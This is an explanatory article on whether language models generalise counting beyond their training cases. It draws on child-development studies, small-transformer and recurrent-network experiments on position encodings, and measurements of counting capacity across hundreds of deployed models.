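# Do language models generalise counting and other learned procedures beyond the cases they were trained on?

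## Learning a rule, and the ways a task can be widened

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. It is trained on a finite set of examples, and people then use it on inputs outside that set. Researchers call an input in-distribution if it resembles the training examples, and out-of-distribution if it differs from them in some stated way. A model that also answers out-of-distribution inputs correctly has generalised. A model can score well on in-distribution inputs either by learning a rule that covers every case or by learning a procedure that works only for cases like those in its training.

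Counting is a convenient task for telling the two apart because its rule is short and uncontroversial, a program can generate as many new cases as an experimenter wants, and every answer is either right or wrong. Models that can do very hard tasks are also surprisingly bad at counting.

On October 16, 2026, an internal Claude research model at the AI company Anthropic found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether *n* variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition is an OR of three variables or their negations. Since 1999, theorists had worked with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c > 0$. Many other hardness results depended on it, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The new algorithm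 runs in time $2^{o(n)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, so the hypothesis is false. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model found the core without human input, writing 14 million tokens of output, and researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

In the same year Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 publicly served models strings of identical items and asked how many there were. Every model whose limit they could locate lost count by 627 items. Their catalogue does not include Anthropic's internal model, and inventing an algorithm is a different kind of achievement from counting, because the inventor can leave a computer to run the algorithm, while the models in this test had to count without tools.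 Still, few people would have guessed that language models could invent algorithms and yet lose count. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls that in 2022 he listed simple arithmetic, such as summing a large collection of numbers, among the things machine learning seemed unable to learn. He had not imagined that models would find proofs for him within five years. Strength at research mathematics is evidently a poor guide to whether a model can carry a simple procedure over to new cases, so that ability must be tested separately.

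### How a model takes in a sequence

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In most counting experiments, each item is one token and each separator is another. If the items are letters written without separators, as in "aaaa", several may merge into one token, so the model receives fewer tokens than there are letters.

Most language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a smaller network then processes each token separately. All tokens go through a layer at the same time. A computation that needs the result of an earlier one has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. Older recurrent networks instead read one token at a time and update a stored state, which suits counting well.

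Attention is a weighted average. For the token at position *t*, the network compares a query vector $q_t$ with a key vector $k_i$ for each token *i* that it can draw on, and averages the value vectors $v_i$ accordingly:

$$\text{Attn}_t = \frac{\sum_i e^{q_t \cdot k_i}\, v_i}{\sum_i e^{q_t \cdot k_i}}$$

This is a problem for counting. If the items are identical and nothing marks their places, every $v_i$ is the same vector, and the average is that vector whether there are three items or three hundred. One distinct token at the start is enough, in principle, to make the average depend on the count. Under equal weights, that token makes up 1/*n* of the average over *n* tokens, and later layers can recover *n* from that fraction. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) bases its account of one form of counting on this idea.

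Transformers usually represent each token's position with a positional encoding. Some designs add this encoding to the token's vector, and others use it to alter the comparison between queries and keys. The choice affects which forms of counting a network can learn, and a network can fail at positions whose encodings did not appear in training.

In a single pass, the network runs once and gives an answer without writing intermediate steps. A chain of thought is a series of steps that the model writes before its answer and can read back, which gives it many runs instead of one. Written steps help most when each one refers to a recognisable place in the input. Dai and Fan point out that a step written partway through a row of identical items has no such place to refer to.

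### Reciting numerals and counting

*Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* (Silver, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) begins with a girl of two and a half who has three crackers. She counts them, "one, two, three", but when her father asks for two, she hands him all three. She knows the order of the number words but hasn't connected them to cardinality, the number of items in a set.

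Chang and Bisk define counting by that connection and add an inductive step. Someone who has learned which sets the first *n* number words refer to must infer that a set with one more item takes the next word on the list. Inductive counting therefore includes totals the learner has never seen. A network can order the numerals perfectly, placing 51 after 50, and still fail to label a row of 51 symbols because its training rows stopped at 50.

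Children learning to count are the standard example of this step. A child in the United States can recite part of the number list at about two, then learns what "one" means, some months later "two", and later still "three". At around four, she discovers that she can use counting to produce a set of any size. On one influential account, she has noticed that each number word means exactly one more item than the word before it, and has extended that pattern to the whole list. Schneider, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Do children use language structure to discover the recursive rules of counting?*, describe learning to count as extracting rules from "a finite training set". Most people know at once which number follows three million and thirty-two, though they have never counted that far.

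The evidence suggests that children learn gradually that each number is one more than the last. In the Unit Task, an experimenter tells a child how many items are in a box, adds one, and asks whether there are now *N* + 1 or *N* + 2. Many children who count sets accurately know that one more than five is six but fail to infer that one more than twenty-five is twenty-six, although they can recite both numerals. *Starting small* (Schneider, Pankonin and colleagues, 2021) compares two explanations. If children reason from the structure of the number list, their success should depend on how well they know the list. If they have linked particular words to particular set sizes, they should succeed on the words they know, even before they can count properly. The experiments favoured the second explanation. *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?* reports similarly that 84 children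 who could already count sets at first knew only for certain numbers that neighbouring numbers differ by one. Children understand this as a general rule at around age six.

Psychologists reached these conclusions by varying the question and seeing which variations a child could handle. One test in *Everything is Infinite* has children give the next number in an invented "Mobi language", where having memorised the English number words is not enough. The same method works on language models.

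### Eight ways to widen one question

Suppose an experimenter trains a model to answer the question "how many a's are in this sequence?" for sequences of one to fifty a's separated by commas. The experimenter can then widen the task in at least eight ways.

The task of counting a's in a row can be widened in several ways. The row can grow to seventy a's, which tests length generalisation, meaning success on inputs longer than any seen in training on the same task. The symbol can change from a to b. Chang and Bisk compare this to expecting a person who has counted a hundred bananas, but never as many as a hundred apples, to manage a hundred apples. They treat it as a sanity check because the large totals have already appeared with another symbol, so no induction is necessary. The separator can change from a comma to a semicolon or a line break without changing the total. Other letters can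 be mixed in as distractors, so that the model has to select what to count.

One way to widen a counting task is to change the starting number. If 31 is put in front of a row of a's, the first a is counted as 32. This is useful because training can then include every numeral up to 100 without any row having more than fifty items. *Transparent number-naming system gives only limited advantage for preschooler's numerical development* reports that reciting from a number other than one is also among the more advanced skills for children. Another way is to count modulo ten, which starts again from zero after nine, so 23 a's give 3. This needs only ten different answers however long the row is, but the network has to keep repeating the cycle correctly.

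A counting task can be widened by rewording the instruction, for instance to "give the number of times a occurs below". Counting can also become one step of a larger task, such as deciding whether a row holds more a's than b's.

### What a rule, a table and a shortcut predict

Three procedures would score perfectly on the training rows. A general rule starts at zero, adds one for each a and gives the total. A lookup table stores each of the fifty rows with its answer. A shortcut solution gives right answers on the training cases without following the general rule. Many shortcuts are possible, and one of the simplest uses position. A row of *n* a's with commas between them has 2*n* − 1 tokens, so a network can take the position of the last token in the row, add one and halve the result without checking what the tokens are.

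| Widening | General rule | Lookup table | Position shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer row (70 a's) | Right | Fails from 51 on | Right, if position codes still work at that length |
| Another symbol | Right | Fails unless training had rows of b's | Right |
| Another separator | Right | Fails unless training had that separator | Right for a one-token separator; about half too high for a two-token one |
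| Distractors (20 a's, 10 b's) | 20 | Fails; there are too many mixtures to store | 30 |
| New start (31, then 20 a's) | 51 | Right only for stored pairs of start and length | 21 |
| Modulo ten (23 a's) | 3, with one added step | Fails without new entries | 3, with one added step |
| Changed wording | Right, if the model understands the question | Fails if the entries include the wording | Wrong if a longer question in front shifts the positions |
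| Step in a larger task (more a's than b's?) | Right, if the next step can use the totals | Fails unless training had the whole question | No answer: one total for both letters |

A model's errors can be more informative than its score. If it is asked to count the a's in a row of twenty a's and ten b's, an answer of 30 suggests that it counts every letter. The way accuracy declines with length also helps to distinguish a stored table from a rule. If the model relies on a table that ends at fifty, accuracy should drop sharply at fifty-one, whereas if it applies a rule with occasional slips, accuracy should fall gradually. For example, if each addition succeeds with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the whole count is right about 95 per cent of the time for fifty items and 74 per cent for three hundred.

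Real learners can also mix procedures. When English-speaking children count as high as they can, they often stop at 29 or 39. Schneider and colleagues take this as a sign that the children build the numbers within a decade by rule but have to memorise each decade word. A table can also be less specific than the one above. If its entries held amounts regardless of the symbol, it would pass a test with a different letter but still fail at fifty-one.

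### Reading a pass, and reading a failure

Passing a test on one widened version of a task rules out only the procedures that would have failed that test. The position shortcut works as well as the rule when the symbol changes, so success with b's is little evidence of success on rows with distractors. Children also succeed on some versions of a task before others. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* describes an experiment in which four-year-olds could generally say how many ducks stood in a row and draw a circle around them, but only children of five and over could generally say how many there would be if they counted from the other end. Chang and Bisk trained a small, four-layer transformer that got about 99 per cent right on longer rows with a new starting number, but the same design scored about 12 per cent on counts modulo ten, even at the training length.

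Failures are just as easy to misread. If no training example contains the numeral 51, a network may fail at fifty-one items because it hasn't learned that numeral. If the row extends past the positions it was trained on, the position code may cause the failure. Chang and Bisk separate these problems from unfamiliar cardinality, the problem relevant to inductive counting. They design their training data so that the numerals and position codes are familiar but the totals are new. Schneider and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in interpreting children's highest counts. A child who stops at 29 can often continue after a prompt, so she knows more of the rule than her first stop suggests. Some children who make a mistake at 32 cannot continue even with help, which looks more like reciting a memorised list.

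The form of the answer also affects the result. Psychologists usually measure number knowledge by asking a child to hand over a set of a given size, and Silver and colleagues warn that this may underestimate what the child understands. They had children point to one of two pictures instead. A choice between two answers can overestimate understanding, because guessing alone gives 50 per cent. In the original Unit Task, children who could count scored only 67 per cent on sets of four and five. With language models, the prompt, the limit on output length and the program that reads the reply can all cause failures unrelated to counting. Dai and Fan therefore repeated some of their tests with the total in English words or in separate digits, to check whether the difficulty was in writing out the number.

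Outsiders rarely know which lengths, symbols and wordings were in a deployed model's training data, so even with a careful test they cannot be sure that a row of three hundred a's is new to it. An experimenter who trains a small network from scratch has generated every training example and therefore knows exactly which cases are new to the network.

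## Counting taught from scratch to small networks

Chang and Bisk trained small transformers to count rows of up to fifty items and tested them on rows of up to a hundred. They separately controlled which positions, numerals and totals a network was exposed to before the test, which let them identify what goes wrong at the fifty-first item.

### The networks and the scoring

The transformers copy the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but have only one, two or four layers. Some theoretical work treats counting as a basic operation that a transformer can perform in a single layer. If so, four layers should be ample. Each numeral is one token. The network reads a row of a's and gives a running total at every a, so the fiftieth a should produce 50. One row of fifty therefore trains the network on every total from 1 to 50. The network has to work out each total in a single pass, because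 its answers do not go back into the input. At the fiftieth a, it cannot look up its previous answer, 49, and add one.

The scores are averages over positions, and the generalisation scores include only answers beyond the training length. A score of 46 per cent could mean that a network counts correctly up to 73 and then fails, or that it makes scattered errors from 51 to 100. Chang and Bisk trained each design five times from different random starting points and tested it every 30,000 steps. They wanted an upper bound, so they reported the highest score that any run reached in any test. The median of the five runs, given in their appendix, is sometimes far lower.

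They compared five ways of handling position:

- No encoding: the network gets no position signal, although each token can still attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.
- Sinusoidal encoding: a fixed pattern of values from sine waves, different for each position, is part of the token's vector from the start.
- Learned absolute encoding: each position number has its own vector, which training adjusts and the network adds to the token's vector.
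- Rotary encoding: the query and key vectors turn through an angle that grows with position, so their comparison depends on the distance between tokens.
- Scalar encoding: one entry of the token's vector holds a single number that gives the position.

### Three obstacles at item fifty-one

A network trained to count up to fifty items can fail at fifty-one because the position, the numeral, or the total is new.

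Chang and Bisk started the numbering of each training row at a random point, so that the network would train on every position code used in the test without seeing longer rows. One row of fifty might occupy positions 1 to 50 and the next positions 38 to 87. The random start also prevents the network from working out the total from the position of the last item alone.

The training data also included rows that recite the numbers up to 100 in order, to make the numerals familiar. The networks recited perfectly but scored 0 per cent on totals above fifty, with every encoding and with both two and four layers. A network can learn to recite from neighbouring pairs of numerals alone, and those pairs don't connect the numeral 51 with a row of fifty-one a's.

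The remaining obstacle is unseen cardinality, where the test has more items to count than training did. A helper token removes this obstacle too. In training, the network counts up to a hundred b's but only up to fifty a's, and it is then tested on up to a hundred a's. With a shifted start, the network counts on from a number at the head of the row. This doesn't remove the obstacle, but it teaches the network to count with the high numerals. The answer 51 is then familiar in the test, but in training the network only reached it by starting from a higher number and counting fewer items.

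| Format | Training example | Test example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, with recitation | Fifty a's: 1, 2, …, 50. Separately, the numerals up to 100 in order | A hundred a's: 1, 2, …, 100 |
| Helper token | Fifty a's: 1, 2, …, 50. A hundred b's: 1, 2, …, 100 | A hundred a's: 1, 2, …, 100 |
| Shifted start | 45, then fifty a's: 46, 47, …, 95 | 0, then a hundred a's: 1, 2, …, 100 |
| Modulo ten | Fifty a's: 1, 2, …, 9, 0, 1, … | A hundred a's, in the same cycle |
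| Selective | Fifty letters of ten kinds. The row "a c c a b a" gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 3 | Up to a hundred letters, none more than ten times |

The next table gives the four-layer transformers' percentage accuracy beyond the training length. Each entry shows the best of five runs, with the median in brackets.

| Format | None | Sinusoidal | Learned | Rotary | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with recitation | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
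| Helper token | 100 (100) | 71.7 (59.9) | 69.3 (68.4) | 100 (100) | 99.8 (65.8) |
| Helper and shifted start | 100 (99.7) | 95.6 (84.3) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 99.8 (84.5) |
| Shifted start | 46.1 (39.2) | 48.6 (36.7) | 51.9 (26.6) | 98.9 (96.6) | 83.8 (30.7) |
| Modulo ten | 11.8 (11.8) | 100 (100) | 100 (99.9) | 11.8 (11.8) | 12.1 (10.2) |
| Selective | 100 (100) | 100 (99.8) | 100 (99.9) | 52.5 (47.6) | 98.2 (95.4) |
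| Selective, modulo four | 91.8 (91.0) | 98.2 (70.2) | 97.3 (95.0) | 39.8 (38.6) | 54.6 (49.9) |

Adding the helper token mostly fixes counting, although two of the encodings reach only about 70 per cent until a shifted start is added too. One-layer networks stayed below 14 per cent even with both, so transferring totals from b's to a's seems to require a second layer. In the slides for their conference talk, Chang and Bisk call the helper task "cheating", because the network has already seen every total with b's.

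The shifted start tests inductive counting, and among the four-layer networks only those with rotary encoding pass it reliably. Scalar encoding reached 83.8 per cent in a lucky run, but its median was 30.7. The gap was wider for two-layer networks with sinusoidal encoding, where the best run scored 78.7 per cent and the median run 2.0.

### How far the rotary network gets

Chang and Bisk then changed the lengths for the four-layer rotary network and enlarged the range of position codes to match. The last column below converts their percentages into numbers of answers.

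| Longest row in training | Longest row in test | Accuracy beyond training | Correct answers beyond training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 84.3% | about 21 of 25 |
| 25 | 100 | 30.9% | about 23 of 75 |
| 25 | 200 | 11.4% | about 20 of 175 |
| 50 | 100 | 98.9% | about 49 of 50 |
| 50 | 200 | 22.1% | about 33 of 150 |

The networks trained on 25 items got roughly 20 further answers right, however long the test was. A network that had learned to add one for every item would have kept answering correctly. The networks trained on 50 items and tested on 100 scored almost perfectly, but they too seem to have extended their counting only by a limited amount, which happened to be enough for the test. Chang and Bisk reach a similar conclusion: they know of no general solution to the shifted-start task that a transformer could be using, and they regard unseen cardinality as the remaining obstacle.

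*Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (Berni, Vullo and Kavuncu, 2026), a partial replication, supports this result. It trained networks on an adapted version of the shifted-start task, with rows of up to 25, and tested them on rows of 200. Some were looped transformers, which send the data through the same layers several times and so allow more steps in sequence within one pass. Looping did not help with counting. Ordinary and looped networks alike averaged between 23 and 27 per cent, with one layer scoring 26.2 per cent when applied four times and 26.0 when applied eight times. These percentages are not directly comparable with Chang and Bisk's, because the networks were much narrower and each average covers only two to four runs. Looping did help on another task, in which the network has to find the last earlier occurrence of a letter, move to the letter after it, and repeat this 32 times.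 There, one layer scored 47 per cent when applied once and about 66 when applied six times.

### Counting in cycles

Counting modulo ten requires no new numerals for longer rows. A one-layer network with sinusoidal position encoding generalised perfectly to rows of a hundred items, as did a two-layer network with learned absolute encoding. The rotary network, which had done best with a shifted start, did little better than guessing even on its training rows.

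The networks that succeed appear to use a method in two steps. Because the position numbers start at a random point, the network must first find the first token in the row. It then compares the current position with that one:

$$\text{answer}_t = (p_t - p_1 + 1) \bmod 10$$

Here $p_1$ is the position number of the first item and $p_t$ that of the current item. (Chang and Bisk print the subtraction with the terms reversed.) Suppose a row starts at position 37. The twenty-third a is then at position 59, and 59 − 37 + 1 = 23, which is 3 modulo ten. The network needs only the last digits, 9 and 7, to get this result. The eighty-sixth a is at position 122, and the last digits 2 and 7 give 2 − 7 + 1 = −4, which is 6 modulo ten. Longer rows use the same ten digits, so the method also works on them without any induction on totals.

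Chang and Bisk checked the two steps separately. They trained one-layer networks to mark the first a in a row of fifty and tested them on rows of 128. Networks with sinusoidal, learned or scalar encoding always found it, while those with rotary or no positional encoding never did. For the subtraction, they fed 128 a's to two-layer networks that had learned to count modulo ten and compared the internal vectors. With sinusoidal or learned encoding, the vectors for positions with the same last digit, such as 1, 11 and 21, lay close together. With scalar encoding, they found no such clusters. The scalar networks can therefore find the first token but have not grouped the positions by last digit, which probably explains why they learned the training rows perfectly but fell to about chance beyond them.

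Rotary encoding fails at the first step because it changes the queries and keys, and therefore the weights in the average, but not the values. When every item is an a, the values are identical, so their average is the same whatever the weights. Every a therefore leaves the first layer with the same vector. The same happens in the second layer, and the network gives one answer at every position. In plain counting, the rotary networks and those without encoding scored 2 per cent on the rows they were trained on.

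A different token at the start of the row breaks the symmetry. When Chang and Bisk added one, both designs learned the training rows perfectly, but beyond the training length the four-layer rotary network reached only 41.6 per cent modulo ten, and the network without encoding 8.6 per cent. In the shifted-start task, the opening number probably acts as a start token, which could explain why rotary encoding succeeded there. Chang and Bisk noticed afterwards that their helper-token rows had also opened with a fixed number, so both designs' good results on that task may partly depend on it.

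### Counting one letter among many

In selective counting, the network counts, for each token, how many times that letter has appeared so far. No letter appears more than ten times, even in the longer test rows, so the counts stay within the range seen in training. With four layers, networks with any position encoding except rotary could still do this on rows twice as long as those in training. With two layers, the network without any position encoding did best, at 94.1 per cent.

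In a row of mixed letters, a network can find the first token without a position signal. That token can attend only to itself, while later tokens blend the vectors of different letters, and the network can distinguish a blended vector from a pure one. Chang and Bisk found that a network with one layer, four dimensions and no positional encoding could identify the first token of such a row, but only if tokens could not attend to later ones. Each token can then attend to those with the same letter, and the network can work out the count from their share of the row. This requires ignoring position, so a positional encoding is a hindrance. Adding an explicit start token made a single layer nearly sufficient with learned encoding, where the score rose from 10.6 to 99.4 per cent, and with no encoding, where it rose from 9.3 to 99.5. With rotary encoding, it rose only from 29.9 to 68.2.

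Chang and Bisk suspect that rotary encoding favours nearby tokens in a way that training cannot easily undo. As evidence, they report that when only the positions of a given pair of letters changed, the pair's attention score varied most with rotary encoding and least with learned encoding. They leave open whether something else contributes.

Modular and selective counting also help show whether failures with a shifted start come from new totals or from longer distances between tokens. A row of a hundred has tokens more than fifty positions apart, but no shifted-start training row does. The helper token cannot separate the two causes, because its long rows of b's make both the distances and the totals familiar. But the networks with sinusoidal and learned encoding scored 100 per cent on modular and selective counting, which involve the longer distances, and got only about half the answers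 right with a shifted start. For these two encodings at least, distance alone does not explain the failure, and unseen cardinality is the likelier cause.

### Networks that keep a running state

A recurrent network can count by making the same small change to its stored state at every item. Chang and Bisk ran the same tasks on two classical designs, the simple recurrent network (RNN) and the LSTM, which adds gates that control what the state keeps. They also tested the newer S4, Mamba and RWKV-6. The table gives accuracy beyond the training length, again the best of five runs, for one layer and then for four.

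| Format | RNN | LSTM | S4 | Mamba | RWKV-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted start | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 96.3 / 100 | 7.8 / 97.5 | 29.4 / 93.8 |
| Modulo ten | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 98.3 / 100 | 11.5 / 16.6 | 8.2 / 12.8 |
| Selective | 94.5 / 85.3 | 100 / 100 | 59.3 / 72.9 | 99.8 / 97.0 | 100 / 100 |
| Selective, modulo four | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 27.8 / 37.8 | 28.2 / 59.7 | 83.1 / 56.8 |

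A one-layer LSTM extended every task, and its median scores were also 100 per cent. The simple RNN fell short only on selective counting. Among the newer designs, S4 handled uniform rows about as well as the classical networks but did badly when it had to select a letter. Mamba and RWKV-6 selected well but could not extend a cycle of ten. Mamba's results with a shifted start were also unstable, with a four-layer median of 51.7 per cent against a best run of 97.5. The comparison with transformers is slightly uneven, since Chang and Bisk searched over learning rates, widths and other settings for the recurrent networks but give a single configuration for the transformers.

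They trace the difference to the way the state changes. A simple RNN computes

$$h_t = \sigma(W_{hh}h_{t-1} + W_{ih}x_t + b)$$

where $h_t$ is the state after token *t*, $x_t$ is the token's vector and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. S4 leaves out $\sigma$. Without it, a computer can merge many updates into one operation and train on all tokens at once, which makes such models practical at large scale. RWKV-6 similarly keeps a weighted average of the past in which older tokens fade. Chang and Bisk suspect that these restrictions cost the newer networks some of the flexibility that counting needs.

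More recent recurrent designs have recovered some of this ability. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) compares Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM. xLSTM comes from the group of Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM and is also an author of the comparison. The paper distinguishes accumulation, which plain counting requires, from state tracking, which means updating a running value with each token. Counting modulo ten is a simple case of state tracking. xLSTM solved both kinds of task on artificial sequences much longer than those it was trained on. Some layers in the xLSTM family must process tokens strictly in order, so this result is compatible with Chang and Bisk's view that fully parallel training has a drawback. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in a benchmark for 24 network designs.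 Its counting task requires more memory than Chang and Bisk's, because the network sees which letters to report on only after a row of 124 tokens and must keep a tally of all the letters until then.

Another approach adds a recurrent state to a transformer. In *Rational Transductors* (2026), a two-layer network built this way, with no positional encoding, extended counting modulo five to longer rows. The paper attributes the ordinary transformer's failure to a fundamental inability to carry positional information past its training length. Chang and Bisk's results qualify this, because their transformers did extend modular counting once training with shifted positions had covered the position codes that longer rows need. Chang and Bisk still had to fix the range of those codes before training, whereas a recurrent state has no such limit.

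### One procedure or one for each length

The position method for modular counting works because every item adds exactly one. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) studied a task where items can add different amounts. The network reads a row of numbers and keeps their running sum modulo *m*, so it can use two positions to work out how many numbers have passed but not what they add up to. With *m* = 5, rows of up to twenty numbers and an answer at every token, a six-layer transformer needed about two million training examples, while an LSTM needed 80.

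To find out whether a network applies one procedure at all lengths, they compared the cost of learning the lengths separately and together:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

$N_n$ is the smallest number of examples a network needs to learn rows of length *n* alone, and $N_{\text{joint}}$ is the number one network needs to learn all lengths from 2 to *L*. $\kappa$ compares the total for separate networks with $N_{\text{joint}}$, and is well above one if examples of one length help with the others. For transformers, $\kappa$ was about one or lower in every answer format. It was 0.28 when the network wrote out the partial sums after reading the row, which means that training on all lengths together took more examples than training a separate network for each. For the LSTM, $\kappa$ was far above one when the network answered at every token or only at the end. Mamba's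 $\kappa$ was closer to the transformer's.

The same contrast appeared at twice the training length. LSTMs that answered at every token stayed perfect for every modulus up to fifteen, while the transformers hardly ever rose above chance. A state-space network in which each token selects a full matrix to apply to the state did as well as the LSTMs, even though its state update has no nonlinear function. The lack of a nonlinearity therefore cannot be the whole reason Mamba and RWKV-6 fail at modular counting. How freely the input can change the state seems to matter more.

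The transformers' failure at double length may be partly due to position embeddings that were never trained, since the main model follows the standard GPT-2 design. This problem does not affect $\kappa$, which involves only lengths seen in training. Even within that range, the transformers seem to have learned each length largely separately.

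## How far deployed models count

Outsiders cannot check which row lengths were missing from a deployed model's training data, but they can lengthen a row one item at a time and see where the answers go wrong. Dai and Fan did this with 205 models, and the pattern of errors gives some evidence about what the models have learned.

### Measuring counting capacity

The model must count how many times "a" occurs in a row of a's separated by commas, under a system instruction to return only one integer. The rows grow by one item at a time, from one item to at most 3,000, and the model gets one attempt at each length. It has no tools and can write at most 8,192 tokens. A reply is correct only if it gives the exact total.

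Notes like "43 so far" are nearly useless for counting a row of identical items, because nothing in the row shows which item was the 43rd. In a list of different words, a model could write "43 so far, up to *lamp*" and continue from there.

Dai and Fan define counting capacity as the length up to which a model gives the exact count more often than not. They don't use the first wrong answer, because in 284 of their 296 measurements the model was right again at some greater length. (Many models can answer with or without reasoning, and each setting is a separate measurement.) Instead they try every possible cut in the record. For a cut after the first *k* of *n* lengths, with $c_1$ right answers before it and $c_2$ after it, they compute

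$$\ell(k) = F(c_1, k) + F(c_2, n-k), \qquad F(c, m) = c \ln \frac{c}{m} + (m-c) \ln \frac{m-c}{m}$$

where $F(c, m)$ measures how well one constant rate of success fits *c* right answers in *m* attempts, and $0 \ln 0$ counts as zero. The capacity is the cut with the highest $\ell$, provided that the rate is above one half before the cut and below one half after it. The two rates must also fit better than a single rate by more than $\ln n$.

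Suppose a model is right at every length up to 60 except 41, and wrong at every length from 61 to 100 except 70. A cut at 60 gives a log-likelihood of $\ell \approx -9.8$, compared with about −38.2 for a cut at 40 and −67.3 for a single accuracy rate across all lengths. The capacity is therefore 60, despite the error at 41.

Only exact answers are scored as correct, so a rough sense of the row's size is not enough. A model that guessed with equal probability among four values, one of them always right, would have less than a one in a thousand chance of appearing to count reliably over 49 lengths.

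Dai and Fan published an earlier version in May 2026 under the title *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*. It covered just over a hundred model variants and used a different procedure. Each model was given 16 rows of random length within a range, and moved to longer rows if the error stayed below 5 per cent. Dai and Fan concluded that models count with a finite set of internal states, "analogous to counting on fingers", and start guessing when these run out. The current version no longer makes that comparison, and other results are also evidence against it. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, and Bai and Mehrotra, in *Count Me If You Can*, report that the count can still be read from a network's internal activity when its answer is wrong.

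### Where the models lose count

The median capacity was 50 items. The lowest was 2, for the small model Llama 3.2 1B, and the highest was 627, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. These figures come from 256 measurements, covering 185 models, in which wrong answers determined the limit. Most of the other measurements ended because the model reached its maximum output length, so they give only a lower bound.

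Accuracy falls abruptly with length. In five repeated scans, Claude Fable 5 got at least 80 per cent of answers right at lengths up to 313, and at most 20 per cent right by 345. Across ten models with repeated scans, this fall typically spanned about a tenth of the model's capacity. If the models were adding one for each item and making occasional independent mistakes, accuracy would decline much more slowly. Falling from 80 to 20 per cent would take about seven times as many items, since $\ln 0.2 / \ln 0.8 \approx 7.2$, and Claude Fable 5 would not reach 20 per cent until about 2,260. The models' method therefore works up to a certain size and then breaks down, rather than making occasional mistakes at every size. This may be because it covers only a memorised range or because the network cannot represent larger totals precisely enough.

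Newer models do somewhat better on the whole:

| Release year | Measurements | Median capacity | Middle half of capacities | Median context window, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 35 | 27–44 | 12,288 |
| 2024 | 22 | 27 | 21–36 | 128,000 |
| 2025 | 106 | 44 | 32–84 | 230,400 |
| 2026 | 124 | 56 | 43–115 | 1,000,000 |

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Dai and Fan point out that it grew about 80-fold from 2023 to 2026, while the median counting capacity rose only 1.6-fold. But the 2023 figure is based on four models. Starting from 2024, the capacity doubled and the window grew about eightfold. Either way, counting has improved much less than the context window has grown.

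Newer models often have lower capacities than older ones in the same family. Four versions of Claude Opus, from 4 to 4.6, had capacities between 573 and 627, but Opus 4.7 scored about 157, and Opus 5 scored 179 without reasoning and 132 with it. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 208 and GPT-5.5 scored 105. xAI's models improved, from 100 for Grok 4.3 to 226 for Grok 4.6. Dai and Fan note that Anthropic charged the same price for the Opus models before and after the drop, and infer that it did not switch to a smaller model. Price is weak evidence of size, though, and the cause of the drop remains unknown. The catalogue covers models available up to around August 2026.

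When a row exceeds a model's counting capacity, the wrong answers follow patterns. Some are off by one to five. In rows of more than about a hundred items, others are off by exactly 50 or 100. Many of the larger errors occur because the model gives the same round number for a wide range of totals.

These errors remained when Dai and Fan asked for the answer in other forms. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors with ordinary numerals, 31 of 62 with English words and 42 of 58 with separate digits. When they asked for only the last digit, it was right for 233 of 240 rows of up to 479 items, although its capacity for the whole number was 367 in the same experiment. Similarly, some of Chang and Bisk's small networks could count modulo ten in rows longer than any they had trained on but could not do ordinary counting at those lengths. The resemblance may be superficial,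 because Gemini writes a median of 1,800 tokens of reasoning before it answers and could drop the hundred during that reasoning.

Repeated measurements usually agree fairly well. When Dai and Fan rescanned ten models around their limits, the results for nine of them had a standard deviation of 6 per cent or less. Scans from shorter lengths varied more, and a single scan could differ from the others by 20 to 30 per cent, so small differences between models mean little.

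The limits and wrong answers are distinctive enough to identify a model. Dai and Fan scanned a reseller's service that offered several Claude models under their own names. The eight listed models they tested had capacities of 460 to 480 and gave the same answers at nearly every length, although the real models' capacities range from 92 to 622. The operator confirmed that one model was behind all the names.

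### Changing the symbol, the separator or the mixture

A model that had learned to count items of any kind would do equally well with any symbol. Dai and Fan tested 16 models on eleven kinds of row, changing either the counted item or the separator. The table shows capacities for seven of the models. The first four columns use commas as the separator, and the last two use the letter a as the counted item.

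| Model | a | b | α | Chinese character 汉 | Space as separator | § as separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 370 | 292 | 96 | 53 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 301 | 289 | 214 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 189 | 214 | 177 | 219 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning | 89 | 89 | 84 | 69 | 42 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 101 | 101 | 84 | 39 | 41 |
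| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 42 | 41 | 32 | 11 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 12 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

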